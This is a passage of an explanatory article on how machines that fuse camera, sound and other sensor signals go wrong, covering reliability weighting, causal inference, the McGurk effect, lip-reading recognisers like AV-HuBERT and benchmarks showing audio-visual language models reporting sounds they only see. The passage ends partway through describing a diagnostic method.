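# When machines combine sight, sound and other sensor signals wrongly

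## What does it mean for a machine to combine its senses wrongly?

Multimodal perception is the use of two or more kinds of sensor signal to work out what is happening in a scene. Each kind of signal, such as sound, video, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), is called a modality. Fusion is the step that combines several modalities into one estimate or answer. Driverless cars fuse camera, lidar and radar readings to locate other road users, some speech recognisers fuse a speaker's voice with their lip movements, and warships fuse radar returns with the radio replies that identify an aircraft. Fusion usually helps because one sensor often detects what another misses, but it can also introduce errors even when every sensor works properly.

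*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such an error with a street scene. A blue car and a woman walking a dog are in view, but the only audible sound is the siren of an ambulance outside the frame. A user asks an audio-visual language model (a large language model that takes in sound and images or video and answers in text) to describe the scene. The answer mentions a car engine and a barking dog, and leaves out the siren. This example was drawn as an illustration, but the researchers also measured the pattern in working models.

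A camera alone could easily detect the car and the dog in that scene, and a microphone alone could easily pick up the siren. The error arises when the system combines the two signals into one account, which includes two sounds that never occurred and omits the siren. If the system were driving a car in traffic, missing the siren would matter much more than reporting a sound the dog never made.

### Where the streams meet

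Engineers usually classify fusion by how much each stream is processed before the streams join. Early fusion joins raw or nearly raw data. A driving system might project lidar distances onto the camera image, so that each pixel carries a depth as well as a colour, and feed the result to a single network. Intermediate fusion first runs each stream through its own encoder, a network that turns raw input into lists of numbers summarising its content, and then joins those summaries. Late fusion produces a separate result from each stream before combining them. The camera channel might output "pedestrian, 12 metres" and the radar channel "moving object, 13 metres", and a last step reconciles the two.

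The choice between early and late fusion affects which errors occur. Early fusion keeps all the data, including faint coincidences such as lips closing at the instant a burst of sound begins, but it needs the streams to line up almost perfectly, since a depth value assigned to the wrong pixel corrupts the input before recognition starts. Late fusion tolerates looser alignment, and an engineer can check afterwards which channel produced which conclusion. However, each channel discards evidence before the results are combined. If the radar channel drops a weak return as clutter, a camera detection at the same spot can't recover it.

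Most audio-visual language models use intermediate fusion. In the design that Selvakumar and colleagues describe, one encoder processes patches of the image and another processes patches of a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. Small learned modules called adapters then convert both outputs into the format the language model uses for words, and the model receives visual, audio and text items in one sequence. AV-HuBERT, a lip-reading speech recogniser that Portillo López (2026) compared with human listeners in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, similarly has separate sound and lip encoders that feed a shared network of 24 layers. The label "intermediate" is slightly imprecise for these systems because mixing begins where the sequences join and continues through every later layer, so there may be no single place where fusion happens.

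In hand-built fusion, engineers write the rules for combining signals. A typical rule pairs a radar return with a camera detection if the two lie within a set distance of each other, then updates a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed and identity. When such a system fails, an investigator can often find the threshold or line of logic responsible. In learned fusion, designers choose the encoders and the order in which components connect, but the network's weights come from training on examples. The finished network may have no distinct part that determines whether two signals belong together, so nobody can simply look up how they were matched. Many deployed systems mix the two approaches, with learned detectors passing their results to a hand-built tracker.

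### Two decisions in every fusion

Every system that combines sensor signals makes two decisions, either explicitly or in effect. The first is association, which is deciding which signals from different sensors, or from different moments, come from the same thing. The second is weighting, which is deciding how much each signal from the same thing should affect the answer.

Kayser and Shams (2015), in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, divide the brain's task the same way. A guest at a cocktail party hears their own name and has to work out which of many faces spoke it. A ventriloquist's audience faces the same problem and gets it wrong, attributing the voice to the puppet. The clues include location, timing, whether the voice suits the face, and what the listener already knew or expected. Kayser and Shams also note that laboratory studies often avoided the association problem by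 using sights and sounds that clearly belonged together.

Selvakumar and colleagues point out that sound and picture are so closely correlated in ordinary video that it is hard to tell whether a model has processed both or has inferred one from the other. A model can therefore do well on such video without a working method of associating the two, and the flaw will show only when the sound doesn't match the picture.

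### How much weight each sensor should get

Weighting has a best answer under simple assumptions. Two sensors measure the same quantity, their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and no value is more likely than another beforehand. The most precise estimate is then an average in which each reading counts in proportion to one over its variance, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* gives the derivation for sight and the sense of balance. For a visual reading x_V and a sound reading x_A, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_A, it comes to:

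estimate = (x_V/σ_V² + x_A/σ_A²) ÷ (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_A²)

variance of the estimate = σ_V²σ_A² ÷ (σ_V² + σ_A²)

Suppose a camera places an object 10 degrees to the right of straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a pair of microphones places it at 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 1 and 9, so vision gets nine tenths of the weight and sound gets one tenth. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 degrees, slightly better than the camera alone. The gain is largest when the two sensors are equally good and the variance halves.

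People do something close to this when they judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch at once. They rely almost entirely on sight when the image is clear, and more on touch as visual noise increases. So modality dominance, where one modality settles the answer, can be correct, as it is when that camera gets nine tenths of the weight. It becomes an error when the question or the evidence calls for the other modality, as when someone asks what a video sounds like.

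Bad weights can make the combined estimate less accurate than one sensor alone. If an engineer swapped the two standard deviations by mistake, the same readings would give an estimate of 19 degrees. Even if both sensors were pointing at the same object, the swapped average would have a true standard deviation of 2.7 degrees, nearly three times that of the camera alone.

A deeper problem is that the formula has no term for disagreement. Readings at 10 and 20 degrees produce an estimate with the same stated precision as readings at 10 and 12. Yet if both sensors were locating one object, the difference between their readings would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 degrees, so a gap of 10 degrees would be rare. A more natural explanation is that the camera and the microphones have found different things. The combined estimate of 11 degrees would then describe a single object that doesn't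 exist, despite its high stated precision.

### When to average at all

The missing step is to work out how probable a common source is. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, set this out as a problem for Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(one source | x_V, x_A) = p·L₁ ÷ (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₂)

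Here p is the probability of a common source before any reading arrives. L₁ measures how well one source explains this pair of readings, and L₂ how well two independent sources explain it. Both depend on a prior for where sources tend to be, which the model takes to be a normal distribution centred straight ahead with standard deviation σ_P. If there is one source, both readings depend on its position, so they follow a joint normal distribution with variances σ_V² + σ_P² and σ_A² + σ_P² and covariance σ_P². If there are two, the variances stay the same and the covariance is zero.

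With σ_P at 15 degrees and even prior odds (p = 0.5), the variances of the two readings are 226 and 234. Their covariance is 225 if they share a source and 0 if they don't. The table shows the calculation for the pair above and for a second pair in which the sound arrives from 12 degrees.

| | Sound at 20° | Sound at 12° |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between sight and sound | 10° | 2° |
| Reliability-weighted average | 11.0° | 10.2° |
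| L₁, one source (× 10⁻⁵) | 1.7 | 218 |
| L₂, two sources (× 10⁻⁵) | 23.6 | 41 |
| Probability of one source | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Best estimate of the sound's position | 18.7° | 10.4° |

Averaging is right for the nearer sound but wrong for the farther one, even though the sensors and their variances are the same in both cases. With the camera reading fixed at 10 degrees, averaging becomes wrong when the sound reaches about 16.5 degrees.

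The last row of the table is a weighted average of two estimates of the sound's position, one assuming a shared source and the other assuming separate sources. Each estimate is weighted by the probability that its assumption is true. For the farther sound, the estimates are 10.96 and 19.23 degrees (the prior pulls both slightly towards the centre), so the average is 0.068 × 10.96 + 0.932 × 19.23, or about 18.7 degrees. This method minimises the average squared error. A machine that has to act may still need to choose one assumption, and even when the probability of a shared source is 0.84, there is about one chance in six that the sound came from something else.

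These results depend partly on p, which no sensor supplies. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.28 reduces the probability for the nearer sound from 0.84 to about 0.67. The average value fitted to people in Körding and colleagues' main experiment was 0.28. Nineteen participants saw brief flashes and heard brief bursts of noise at five positions spread over 20 degrees, and pressed buttons to report where each had been. The causal inference model, with four fitted numbers, accounted for 97 percent of the variance in the responses, compared with 56 percent for a model that always fuses the signals. The always-fuse model also made the data far less probable than a never-fuse model did, and the never-fuse model made them clearly less probable than causal inference did. A quiet laboratory is very different from a street, but the failure of the always-fuse model doesn't seem specific to this set-up. The later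 review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes the same gradual fading of integration across behavioural studies as sight and sound move apart.

To judge whether two readings share a source, a system needs both readings, kept separate. If it stores only the average, "11 degrees, plus or minus 0.95", it loses the evidence that could show the averaging was a mistake. The brain seems to keep both separate and combined estimates. In a brain-imaging study that Kayser and Shams discuss, early sensory areas mostly reflected the separate estimates, one parietal region reflected the fused estimate, and another, farther forward, reflected the mixture that causal inference predicts.

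### Two human errors of the same family

People also misjudge which signals belong together, and two of their errors have supplied much of the vocabulary for machines. McGurk and MacDonald (1976), in *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, showed adults a film of a woman's face mouthing "ga" while the soundtrack played "ba". The adults reported hearing "da". With the syllables swapped, most heard "bagba" or "gaba", and with the sound alone they identified the syllables accurately. MacDonald (2017), in *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, recalls that the pair discovered the effect by accident. They had ordered the mismatched tapes for a study of infants and at first thought the technician had botched the dubbing, until McGurk listened with his eyes closed and then open. In the first published study the illusion affected up to 98 percent of adults and around half of the children, and knowing about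 it did not make it go away. MacDonald regards the explanation as still open. Averaging could account for "da", since the tongue makes a "d" behind the teeth, between the lips of "b" and the back of the mouth for "g", but it does not account for "bagba". The film is an early example of what machine researchers would call a conflict item, a test input whose modalities support different answers. It is designed to make association fail, because voice and lips start together and seem to come from one person, so every ordinary clue favours fusing them.

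The second error, the illusory conjunction, occurs within vision. Someone glances at a red square and a blue triangle and reports a red triangle and a blue square, pairing correctly perceived features wrongly. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers colours, orientations and other features separately and simultaneously, and that focused attention then joins them, one location at a time. Without attention, features may combine at random. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes a test by Treisman and Schmidt in which people briefly saw three coloured letters between two digits, reported the digits first, and then said whether, for instance, a red N had appeared. When the display held a green N and a red X, they wrongly said yes 35 percent of the time. When it held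 a green N and no red, the rate was 22 percent, so plain misperception explains most of the errors and miscombination explains the rest. How far attention is responsible remains in dispute. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that many reported cases come from crowding, the mutual interference of closely spaced items, and that the theory needs revision even for items farther apart. Treisman called the theory "certainly too simple" in a 1988 lecture, as Kristjánsson and Egeth (2019) recount in *How feature integration theory integrated cognitive psychology, neurophysiology, and psychophysics*. Machines make the same error. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, list joining sound and vision into one event as one form of the general binding problem.

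### The kinds of failure

Wrong association means combining signals from different things, or separating signals that come from the same thing. For example, a system might average the direction of a visible object at 10 degrees with that of an unrelated sound at 20 degrees. Another example is a binding error, in which a system correctly detects a feature, a sound or an identity but attaches it to the wrong object. Tests that check only whether the system detected the feature will miss this error.

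Even when the association is correct, a system can weight its readings wrongly, relying too heavily on a poor one or too little on a good one. This may happen because its estimate of a sensor's variance comes from clear weather and the car is now driving in fog. At the extreme, one modality determines the result and the other has no effect. The missing siren looks like a failure of this kind.

The engine and the barking dog are examples of invented content. Neither the video nor the soundtrack contains a bark, so averaging the two with the wrong weights could not have produced one. The model added the sound that usually accompanies a visible dog. This is called cross-modal hallucination, which means reporting something in one modality because another modality suggests it. Such expectations are useful when a signal is faint or missing, but here the soundtrack was available and contradicted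 them.

A blend is different because both inputs contribute to an output that matches neither. "Da" is the classic example, and the estimate of 11 degrees is a numerical one. Blends are hard to diagnose because an investigator who compares the output with each sensor's signal won't find a match.

Misalignment in time or space occurs before any of these failures. The sensors may be accurate and the fusion rule correct, but the readings refer to different moments or use coordinates that don't match. If a camera frame is a tenth of a second old, a car moving at 20 metres per second is now two metres from where the frame shows it. If the camera has rotated by one degree relative to the lidar, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres out of place. Small offsets like these can then cause the other failures. If the microphones in the worked example had a constant error of 8 degrees,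 they would place a sound at 20 degrees instead of 12, and the probability of a common source would fall from 0.84 to 0.07. The system would then split one object into two, even though it reasoned correctly from its readings.

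## Do speech recognisers that read lips mishear in the way people do?

An audio-visual speech recogniser transcribes speech using the sound of a voice and a video of the speaker's mouth. The video helps in a noisy room, but it can cause errors when the lips and sound disagree, as happened with people who watched McGurk and MacDonald's mismatched film. Researchers have tested several recognisers, including AV-HuBERT, with the same kind of mismatch.

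### How AV-HuBERT combines a voice with a mouth

*Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction* (Shi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that splits each second of a recording into 25 frames. For each frame, a single linear layer turns the energy in different frequency bands into a list of audio features, and a larger image network, ResNet-18, turns a small crop of the mouth into a list of visual features. The system joins the two lists end to end and passes the sequence of frames to a shared transformer, a network that can use information from every frame when processing each one. For transcription, a decoder turns the transformer's output into text.

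Sound maps onto words much more easily than lip shapes do, so a network trained on both tends to make too little use of the lips. To counter this, Shi and colleagues keep AV-HuBERT's audio encoder simple and remove either the sound or the video entirely from some training clips, which forces the network to rely on the other. Most of the training needs no transcripts. The software hides stretches of sound and video, and the network learns to predict which automatically discovered speech category each hidden frame belongs to. The software hides video by replacing it with lip movements from another moment, so AV-HuBERT's training already includes lips that don't match the sound.

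Lip video helps in a noisy room because noise spoils the sound but not the picture. Lips also show some things that noise easily masks, such as whether the mouth closed for a "b" or stayed open for a "d". In *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022) measured the benefit using the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

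| Background | Sound alone | Sound and lips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Babble as loud as the speaker (0 dB) | 15.7% | 5.8% |
| One other talker, equally loud (0 dB) | 37.3% | 2.9% |
| Babble with ten times the speaker's power (−10 dB) | 97.5% | 34.9% |

Lip reading helps a recogniser most when the competing sound is one other person talking, because the mouth movements show which of the two voices to transcribe and the sound alone doesn't.

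The last row is less impressive than it looks, because a version of AV-HuBERT trained to read lips without sound made 28.6% errors on the same test set. The comparison is rough because the two versions were trained differently, but it suggests that nearly useless sound was still making the transcript worse. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, found a similar pattern in six recognisers. They masked different combinations of audio and visual features and used the changes in the probability of each output word to calculate each modality's share of the total influence. In most of the models, sound had 63 to 73% of the influence in clean conditions and still had about 40 to 45% at −10 dB. Its share fell by about 30 points in AV-HuBERT, more than in most of the others, but stayed at about 57% at every noise level in Auto-AVSR, another widely used recogniser. These shares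 measure influence, not benefit, so a large share for noisy sound isn't an error in itself. The lip-only result is better evidence that AV-HuBERT gives bad sound too much weight.

### The "ba" and "ga" test

Portillo López used 25 clips in which native Spanish speakers mouthed "ga" while the soundtrack played "ba", and 25 matched clips in which both were "ba". Forty-four Spanish-speaking adults aged 18 to 22 each watched one of the mismatched clips and chose the syllable they had heard.

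| Answer to mismatched clips | AV-HuBERT (25 clips) | People (44, one clip each) |
|---|---|---|
| "da", the blend | 17 (68.0%) | 21 (47.7%) |
| "ba", the sound | 8 (32.0%) | 14 (31.8%) |
| "ga", the lips | 0 | 6 (13.6%) |
| "pa" | 0 | 3 (6.8%) |

AV-HuBERT transcribed the matched clips as "ba" 24 times and "da" once. The difference between 17 blends with mismatched lips and one with matched lips is far too large to be chance, so changing the lips changed the model's output. The model gave its blends an average probability of 82%, about as high as for its correct answers on matched clips. A system that flagged only low-confidence words for review would miss these errors.

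The comparison with people is much weaker. Portillo López treats the match between 32.0% and 31.8% as a sign that the model has captured a human threshold for resisting the influence of lip movements. But there are so few answers that the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 23 percentage points in either direction, and a single clip changes the model's figure by four points. The claim that the model blends significantly more often than people is also weak, because the interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −3 to 44, which is compatible with no difference.

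Portillo López also contrasts a rigid model with variable human perception. People gave a wider range of answers than the model, and that difference is less likely to be chance. But the 44 human answers came from 44 people, who may differ in how easily lip movements sway them, while the model's 25 came from one network. Showing each person a single clip had the advantage of preventing them from learning the trick, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether the variety lies within each person or between people. It would be fairer to show the same people many clips, or to compare people with many separately trained networks.

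More fundamentally, the model's "da" may not have been a blend. The tongue makes both "d" and "g" behind open lips, so the two look much alike on video. If AV-HuBERT would read a silent "ga" as "da", then in those 17 clips it followed the lips rather than the sound. Silent clips would have settled this, but Portillo López doesn't report testing any, or how people did on matched clips.

The result is also limited because it comes from a single pair of syllables. The reversed pair, for which people reported "bagba" rather than a blend, would better test whether a machine mishears as people do.

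The set-up also raises doubts. AV-HuBERT learned from English recordings, and its success on matched "ba" clips doesn't show that it handles a Spanish "da" or "ga" equally well. Portillo López also says he didn't fine-tune the model for the task, but the pre-trained network predicts its own speech categories rather than syllables, so it isn't clear how he obtained the syllable probabilities.

### What training in noise changes

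An older experiment had a control that Portillo López's lacks. Chaabouni, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings*, trained a small network on French sentences and measured how well its internal representations separated a spoken "b" from a "d". With matching lips the score was 93.0%, where 50% is chance. In the control, which used the lips of a "p" because they look the same as those of a "b", it was 92.7%. With the lips of a "g" it fell to 79.6%. Dubbing alone barely changed the score, so the drop came from what the lips showed. The representation moved towards "d", as in the human illusion, but the network still told the two consonants apart most of the time.

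Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, tested networks on whole words. One item paired the sound of "mail" with lips saying "deal", and the expected blend was "nail". They tested versions of AV-HuBERT, the earlier recogniser Deep AVSR, and a small network of their own, and checked which of the three words was closest to each network's representation of the clip. When trained on noisy speech, every network gave both the blend and the word on the lips more often.

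The likely reason is that training strengthens whatever reduces a network's errors. When the sound is clean, it is almost enough to predict the words, so the lips can correct few errors. Noise makes the sound less reliable, so the network gains more from using the lips. Shi, Hsu and Mohamed's results fit this account. They fine-tuned a smaller AV-HuBERT on clean speech and compared versions with and without noise in the earlier stage of training. Training with noise cut the average error rate in noisy tests from 28.2% to 12.5% with lip video, but only from 46.3% to 33.8% with sound alone.

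This resembles reliability weighting, except that the network learns part of the weighting in advance. When Grasse and Tata tested their own network, the version trained in noise relied more on the lips even when the sound was clean. Training a recogniser to cope with noise may therefore make it easier to mislead in a quiet room. Reliance on the lips grew as they raised the training noise to −5 dB, but at −10 and −15 dB the network always followed the sound. They don't know what caused this reversal.

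In this study people chose the blended word more often than any network did, the opposite of Portillo López's result. But people also chose it 74.4% of the time when they heard the sound with a blank screen, so the lips can't have caused most of those answers. The three studies give good evidence that mismatched lip movements can change which consonant a machine reports, but little evidence that this happens to machines as often as to people or for the same reasons.

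### Late, hidden and wrong lips in ordinary use

Users are much more likely to record late video, hands in front of mouths or bad camera angles than to dub "ba" onto "ga", and sometimes even the correct lips increase errors. Jain and Harte (2026), in *AVSRBench*, tested three recognisers on material unlike the broadcast talks that dominate their training. On clear recordings of commands such as "place green at B 4 now", Auto-AVSR's error rate was 12.6% from sound alone and 21.5% when it also saw the speaker's lips. The rate for Llama-AVSR, which uses a large language model to write the transcript, rose from 42.3% to 84.1%. AV-HuBERT's hardly changed, at 42.4% and 43.0%. Seeing the lips reduced Auto-AVSR's errors from 14.0% to 11.7% on similar commands when speakers had loud noise in their headphones and so exaggerated their mouth movements.

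Auto-AVSR seems to give less weight to some poor lip readings but not others. In Jain and Harte's side-view test, moving the camera from the front of the face to the side raised its error rate from 64.9% to 92.5% with lips alone, but only from 11.6% to 11.9% with sound and lips together. This suggests that their conclusion that current systems rely on lip video regardless of its quality is too strong.

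Covered lips matter mainly when the sound is also bad. In *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025) placed images of hands over speakers' mouths for part of each clip. AV-HuBERT had an error rate of 1.6% when the sound was clean and 32.0% in babble at −10 dB. The researchers then added a training stage in which the network predicted features of the clean sound from damaged video, and features of the clean video from damaged sound. This lowered the error rate in the same babble to 26.6%. They had fine-tuned both versions on damaged video, so a recogniser without that training would probably do worse.

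Video calls degrade both sound and picture. In *When AVSR Meets Video Conferencing*, Hunag, Xue and colleagues (2026) sent a standard set of test clips through Zoom and found that Auto-AVSR's error rate rose from 0.9% to 33.1%. With lips alone, it rose from 19.1% to 90.3%. The researchers trace the change in the sound mainly to speech enhancement, the processing that call software uses to clean up voices. Seeing the lips still helped another recogniser, mWhisper-Flamingo, whose error rate on the Zoom clips was 10.4% from sound alone and 9.2% with lips.

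*Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, the 2018 paper that introduced Deep AVSR, tested how delay alone affects recognition by shifting the video and leaving everything else unchanged. It compared two designs. In one, the decoder attended to sound and lips separately, and a single pass through training clips with shifted video almost removed the problem. The other joined the two encodings and still handled the delay poorly after four passes. AV-HuBERT also joins its streams frame by frame, so it might have the same problem, but an eight-year-old result from other networks is weak evidence for that.

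Even in a perfectly synchronised recording, mouth movements usually start 100 to 300 milliseconds before the sound, according to measurements cited in *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios* (2026). A recogniser trained on such recordings can learn that timing. If a video call then delays the picture by 200 milliseconds, lips and sound may seem to start together, which would not match the timing the recogniser learned.

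Published tests that pair a voice with another person's lips are scarce. The closest recent test uses the same speaker's lips from a different moment. *Read My Lips* (2026) describes a system that restores speech lost under noise, using a transcript and the speaker's lip video to generate the missing words. The researchers replaced the correct lips with either a frozen mouth or a stretch of the same video in which the speaker says other words. The frozen mouth made the restored speech worse. Under severe noise, the mismatched lips made it worse still, because the generator followed its transcript less faithfully. The speech got even worse when the system also had to read the words from the mismatched lips.

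## How often do models report sounds they can only see?

Unlike a lip-reading recogniser, which only has to work out which words someone spoke, an audio-visual language model has to answer questions about any sound in a video, including whether a visible object is making one. In a 2026 test, researchers silenced the soundtracks of short videos, and five of the six models still reported a matching sound on more than 80% of them. On balanced sets of yes/no questions, several widely tested open models get about a quarter of the answers wrong. Both figures come from tests that deliberately mismatch picture and sound, so neither is the error rate an ordinary user would see.

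### Why ordinary videos hide the problem

Picture and sound usually agree in ordinary video, so a model can score well without using the sound. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching him.

Removing the soundtrack and measuring the drop in score doesn't reliably show how much a model uses sound. On the questions in *OmniVideo-100K* (2026), the open model Qwen3-Omni scored 49.7% with picture and sound, 47.1% with the picture alone and 46.1% with the sound alone. Another open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, fell further without the sound, from 55.3% to 47.9%. Qwen3-Omni's small loss could mean that it makes little use of sound, or that the picture was enough to answer most of the questions.

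Conflict items can tell these apart, because a model that answers a question about the sound from the picture will get them wrong.

### Making picture and sound disagree

Some conflicts between sight and sound occur naturally. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) show a clip of a police car with its siren off, and a model reported a siren. Such clips are realistic, but researchers have to find them and check that the object is silent. Most tests therefore use edited soundtracks, and each kind of edit isolates something different.

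- Muting the whole soundtrack leaves nothing to hear. Any sound the model reports must come from the picture, the wording of the question or a habit of saying yes.
- Muting one instrument in a group is harder for the model, which has to notice that one sound is missing while similar sounds continue.
- Replacing the soundtrack with an unrelated sound, such as rain over a concert, tests for two errors at once. The model may invent the music and may also fail to report the rain.
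- Swapping soundtracks between clips also tests for both errors, and it lets researchers use every sound with both a matching and a conflicting picture.
- Shifting the soundtrack by a second or two keeps the right sound but puts it at the wrong time. A model can recognise a crash by eye and by ear and still fail to notice that the two don't coincide.

A model's result can depend on the question as well as the edit. Answering "Is there a cello sound?" only requires listening, whereas answering "Does the sound match the picture?" requires comparing the two, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

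### What the early benchmarks found

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,136 short videos, of which 1,106 are real clips and 1,030 have a soundtrack from another video. Half of its 5,302 yes/no questions have the answer "yes". The questions ask whether a visible object is making a sound (2,290), whether an audible object is visible (1,136), or whether picture and sound match (1,876). A separate task asks for a written description. GPT-4 used existing captions and automatic picture labels to sort the objects in each clip into those seen, heard or both, and people checked the results.

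The six models in the main experiment did badly on questions about the sounds of visible objects. The best, PandaGPT, scored 61.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to every question and scored 50.2%. A model that says yes to everything would do the same with no picture, so this result isn't evidence that the picture misled it.

Kim and colleagues also tested three somewhat newer models, with and without the picture. The published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers are enough to calculate how often each model reported a sound from a silent object.

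| Model | False reports with picture and sound | False reports with sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA2 | 38% | 17% |
| Video-SALMONN | 47% | 24% |
| Gemini-Flash | 69% | 64% |

Removing the picture roughly halved the false reports from Video-LLaMA2 and Video-SALMONN, so the picture caused many of them. Gemini-Flash made nearly as many false reports without the picture as with it, mostly because it tended to agree that it heard whatever the question named. The picture also helped Video-LLaMA2 recognise real sounds. It correctly recognised 87% of them with the picture and 76% without it.

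Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) published a second benchmark in the same month in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, often shortened to CMM. It has 1,200 samples in six groups of 200. Each sample comes with one question about something present and one about something absent. In the visual dominance group, the questions are about sounds that the picture suggests. In one clip, a hammer is in view while someone plans a woodworking project, but the soundtrack contains only speech and birdsong. The model has to say whether it heard hammering.

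Leng and colleagues score questions about real and absent sounds separately, which exposes models that always answer yes or always answer no. In the visual dominance group, Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 82.5% of the real sounds but correctly rejected only 34.0% of the absent ones. GroundingGPT recognised 99.5% and rejected 1.0%. Reka-core erred the other way, rejecting 69.4% of absent sounds but recognising only 35.6% of real ones.

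When Leng and colleagues gradually blurred the picture in one such example, the probability of a false "yes" fell, which is direct evidence that the picture was causing the error. But another group of questions in the benchmark uses sound clips with no picture, and Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered "no" for only 14.5% of the absent sounds in that group. Those questions may be harder, since some ask about similar sounds, such as barking when a dog only whimpers. Even so, the result suggests that a low score for visual dominance partly reflects poor sound recognition.

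AV-ConfuseBench, from *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller, with 73 questions about 39 videos of groups playing instruments. The researchers muted one instrument in each video and asked models whether it was making a sound. They even warned the models in the prompt that an instrument was muted.

| Model | Correctly said the instrument was silent |
|---|---|
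| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 9.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni-7B | 5.5% |
| Video-LLaMA2-7B | 2.7% |

The right answer is always "no", so a model that answered "no" every time would score 100%, and a low score could come from a tendency to say "yes". The test has so few questions that the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score runs from about 57% to 78%.

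In a second test, Ye and colleagues used an open question that named no sound, so models couldn't score badly on sound just by agreeing, as they could with a yes/no question. They replaced the soundtracks of 20 videos with wind, birdsong, rain, thunder or an electric drill, and asked models to describe what they saw and heard. Another AI model graded the descriptions from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.66 for the picture and 2.83 for the sound, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 4.32 and 1.02.

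### How newer models do

Wen and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of muting, swapping and shifting. They compared each model's accuracy on original and edited videos of people slipping, crashing and breaking things. These events create a strong expectation of a particular sound.

| Model | Is there a sound? Original / muted | Does it fit the picture? Original / swapped | Is it in time? Original / shifted |
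|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% / 13.4% | 93.6% / 18.3% | 54.9% / 46.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% / 0.0% | 75.4% / 37.3% | 100.0% / 1.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100.0% / 19.0% | 95.8% / 4.9% | 83.8% / 13.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3% / 2.1% | 89.4% / 15.3% | 73.9% / 9.9% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 95.7% / 54.9% | 90.1% / 15.5% | 54.2% / 20.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 66.2% / 4.2% | 88.7% / 19.9% | 35.9% / 26.8% |

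The high scores on original clips are misleading on their own. Qwen3-Omni scored 100% for timing on these clips because it answered "in time" to almost everything, including 98% of the clips whose sound was two seconds early or late.

Qwen3-Omni detected 37.3% of the swapped soundtracks, the most of any model, but it also got 24.6% of the original clips wrong. If those errors were all false alarms, it flagged swapped clips only about 13 percentage points more often than original ones. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the difference was less than one point, so swapping the soundtrack had almost no effect on its answers.

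Wen and colleagues also queried GPT-5.5 but left it out of the scores because the interface they used didn't accept sound with video. Their results may not hold for the newest models. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a later model in the Qwen series that scores 63.4% on OmniVideoBench, a general audio-visual test, up from 53.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. This is a clear overall improvement, but a general score doesn't measure how much of it comes from listening.

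*C³PO* (2026) tests models on questions with four possible answers, some of which involve contradictory sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.2% overall and Qwen3-Omni 44.0%, both well below people's scores. Among the questions with contradictory sound, average accuracy was 33% on one type and 92% on another, so a single rate for "conflict" depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

Open models have improved on the two older yes/no benchmarks. *CAD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline scores of 74.3% to 75.7% for four models on AVHBench's questions about the sounds of visible objects. The later *PACD* (2026) reports baseline scores of 70.8% to 73.4% for three of those models. VideoLLaMA2-AV's score differed by almost five points between the two papers. Published scores for Qwen2.5-Omni vary more widely, from 66.7% to 77.4%, perhaps because the papers used different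 model sizes, prompts and video sampling. Small score differences between models tested in separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Measuring the picture's share of an answer

A model may get a conflict item wrong because it fails to recognise the sound or because the picture overrides the sound, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Ma and Lin designed the Factorized Modality Diagnostic (*Seeing What Should Be Heard*, 2026) to measure the effects of picture and sound separately, using a still image and a sound clip from each video.

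The test starts with a question such as "Is there a cello sound?" and two real clips with different answers. The answer is yes for the first clip, in which a cellist is playing, and no for the second, in which someone is playing a trumpet. The first clip's image and sound are labeled "own", and the second clip's are labeled "other". Combining each image with each sound gives four inputs, which are the two original clips and two in which the image and sound conflict.

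For each input, the researchers record the answer margin, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to "no". A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes". A margin of 3 makes "yes" about 20 times as probable as "no", and a margin of −3 does the reverse. Suppose a model produced these invented margins:

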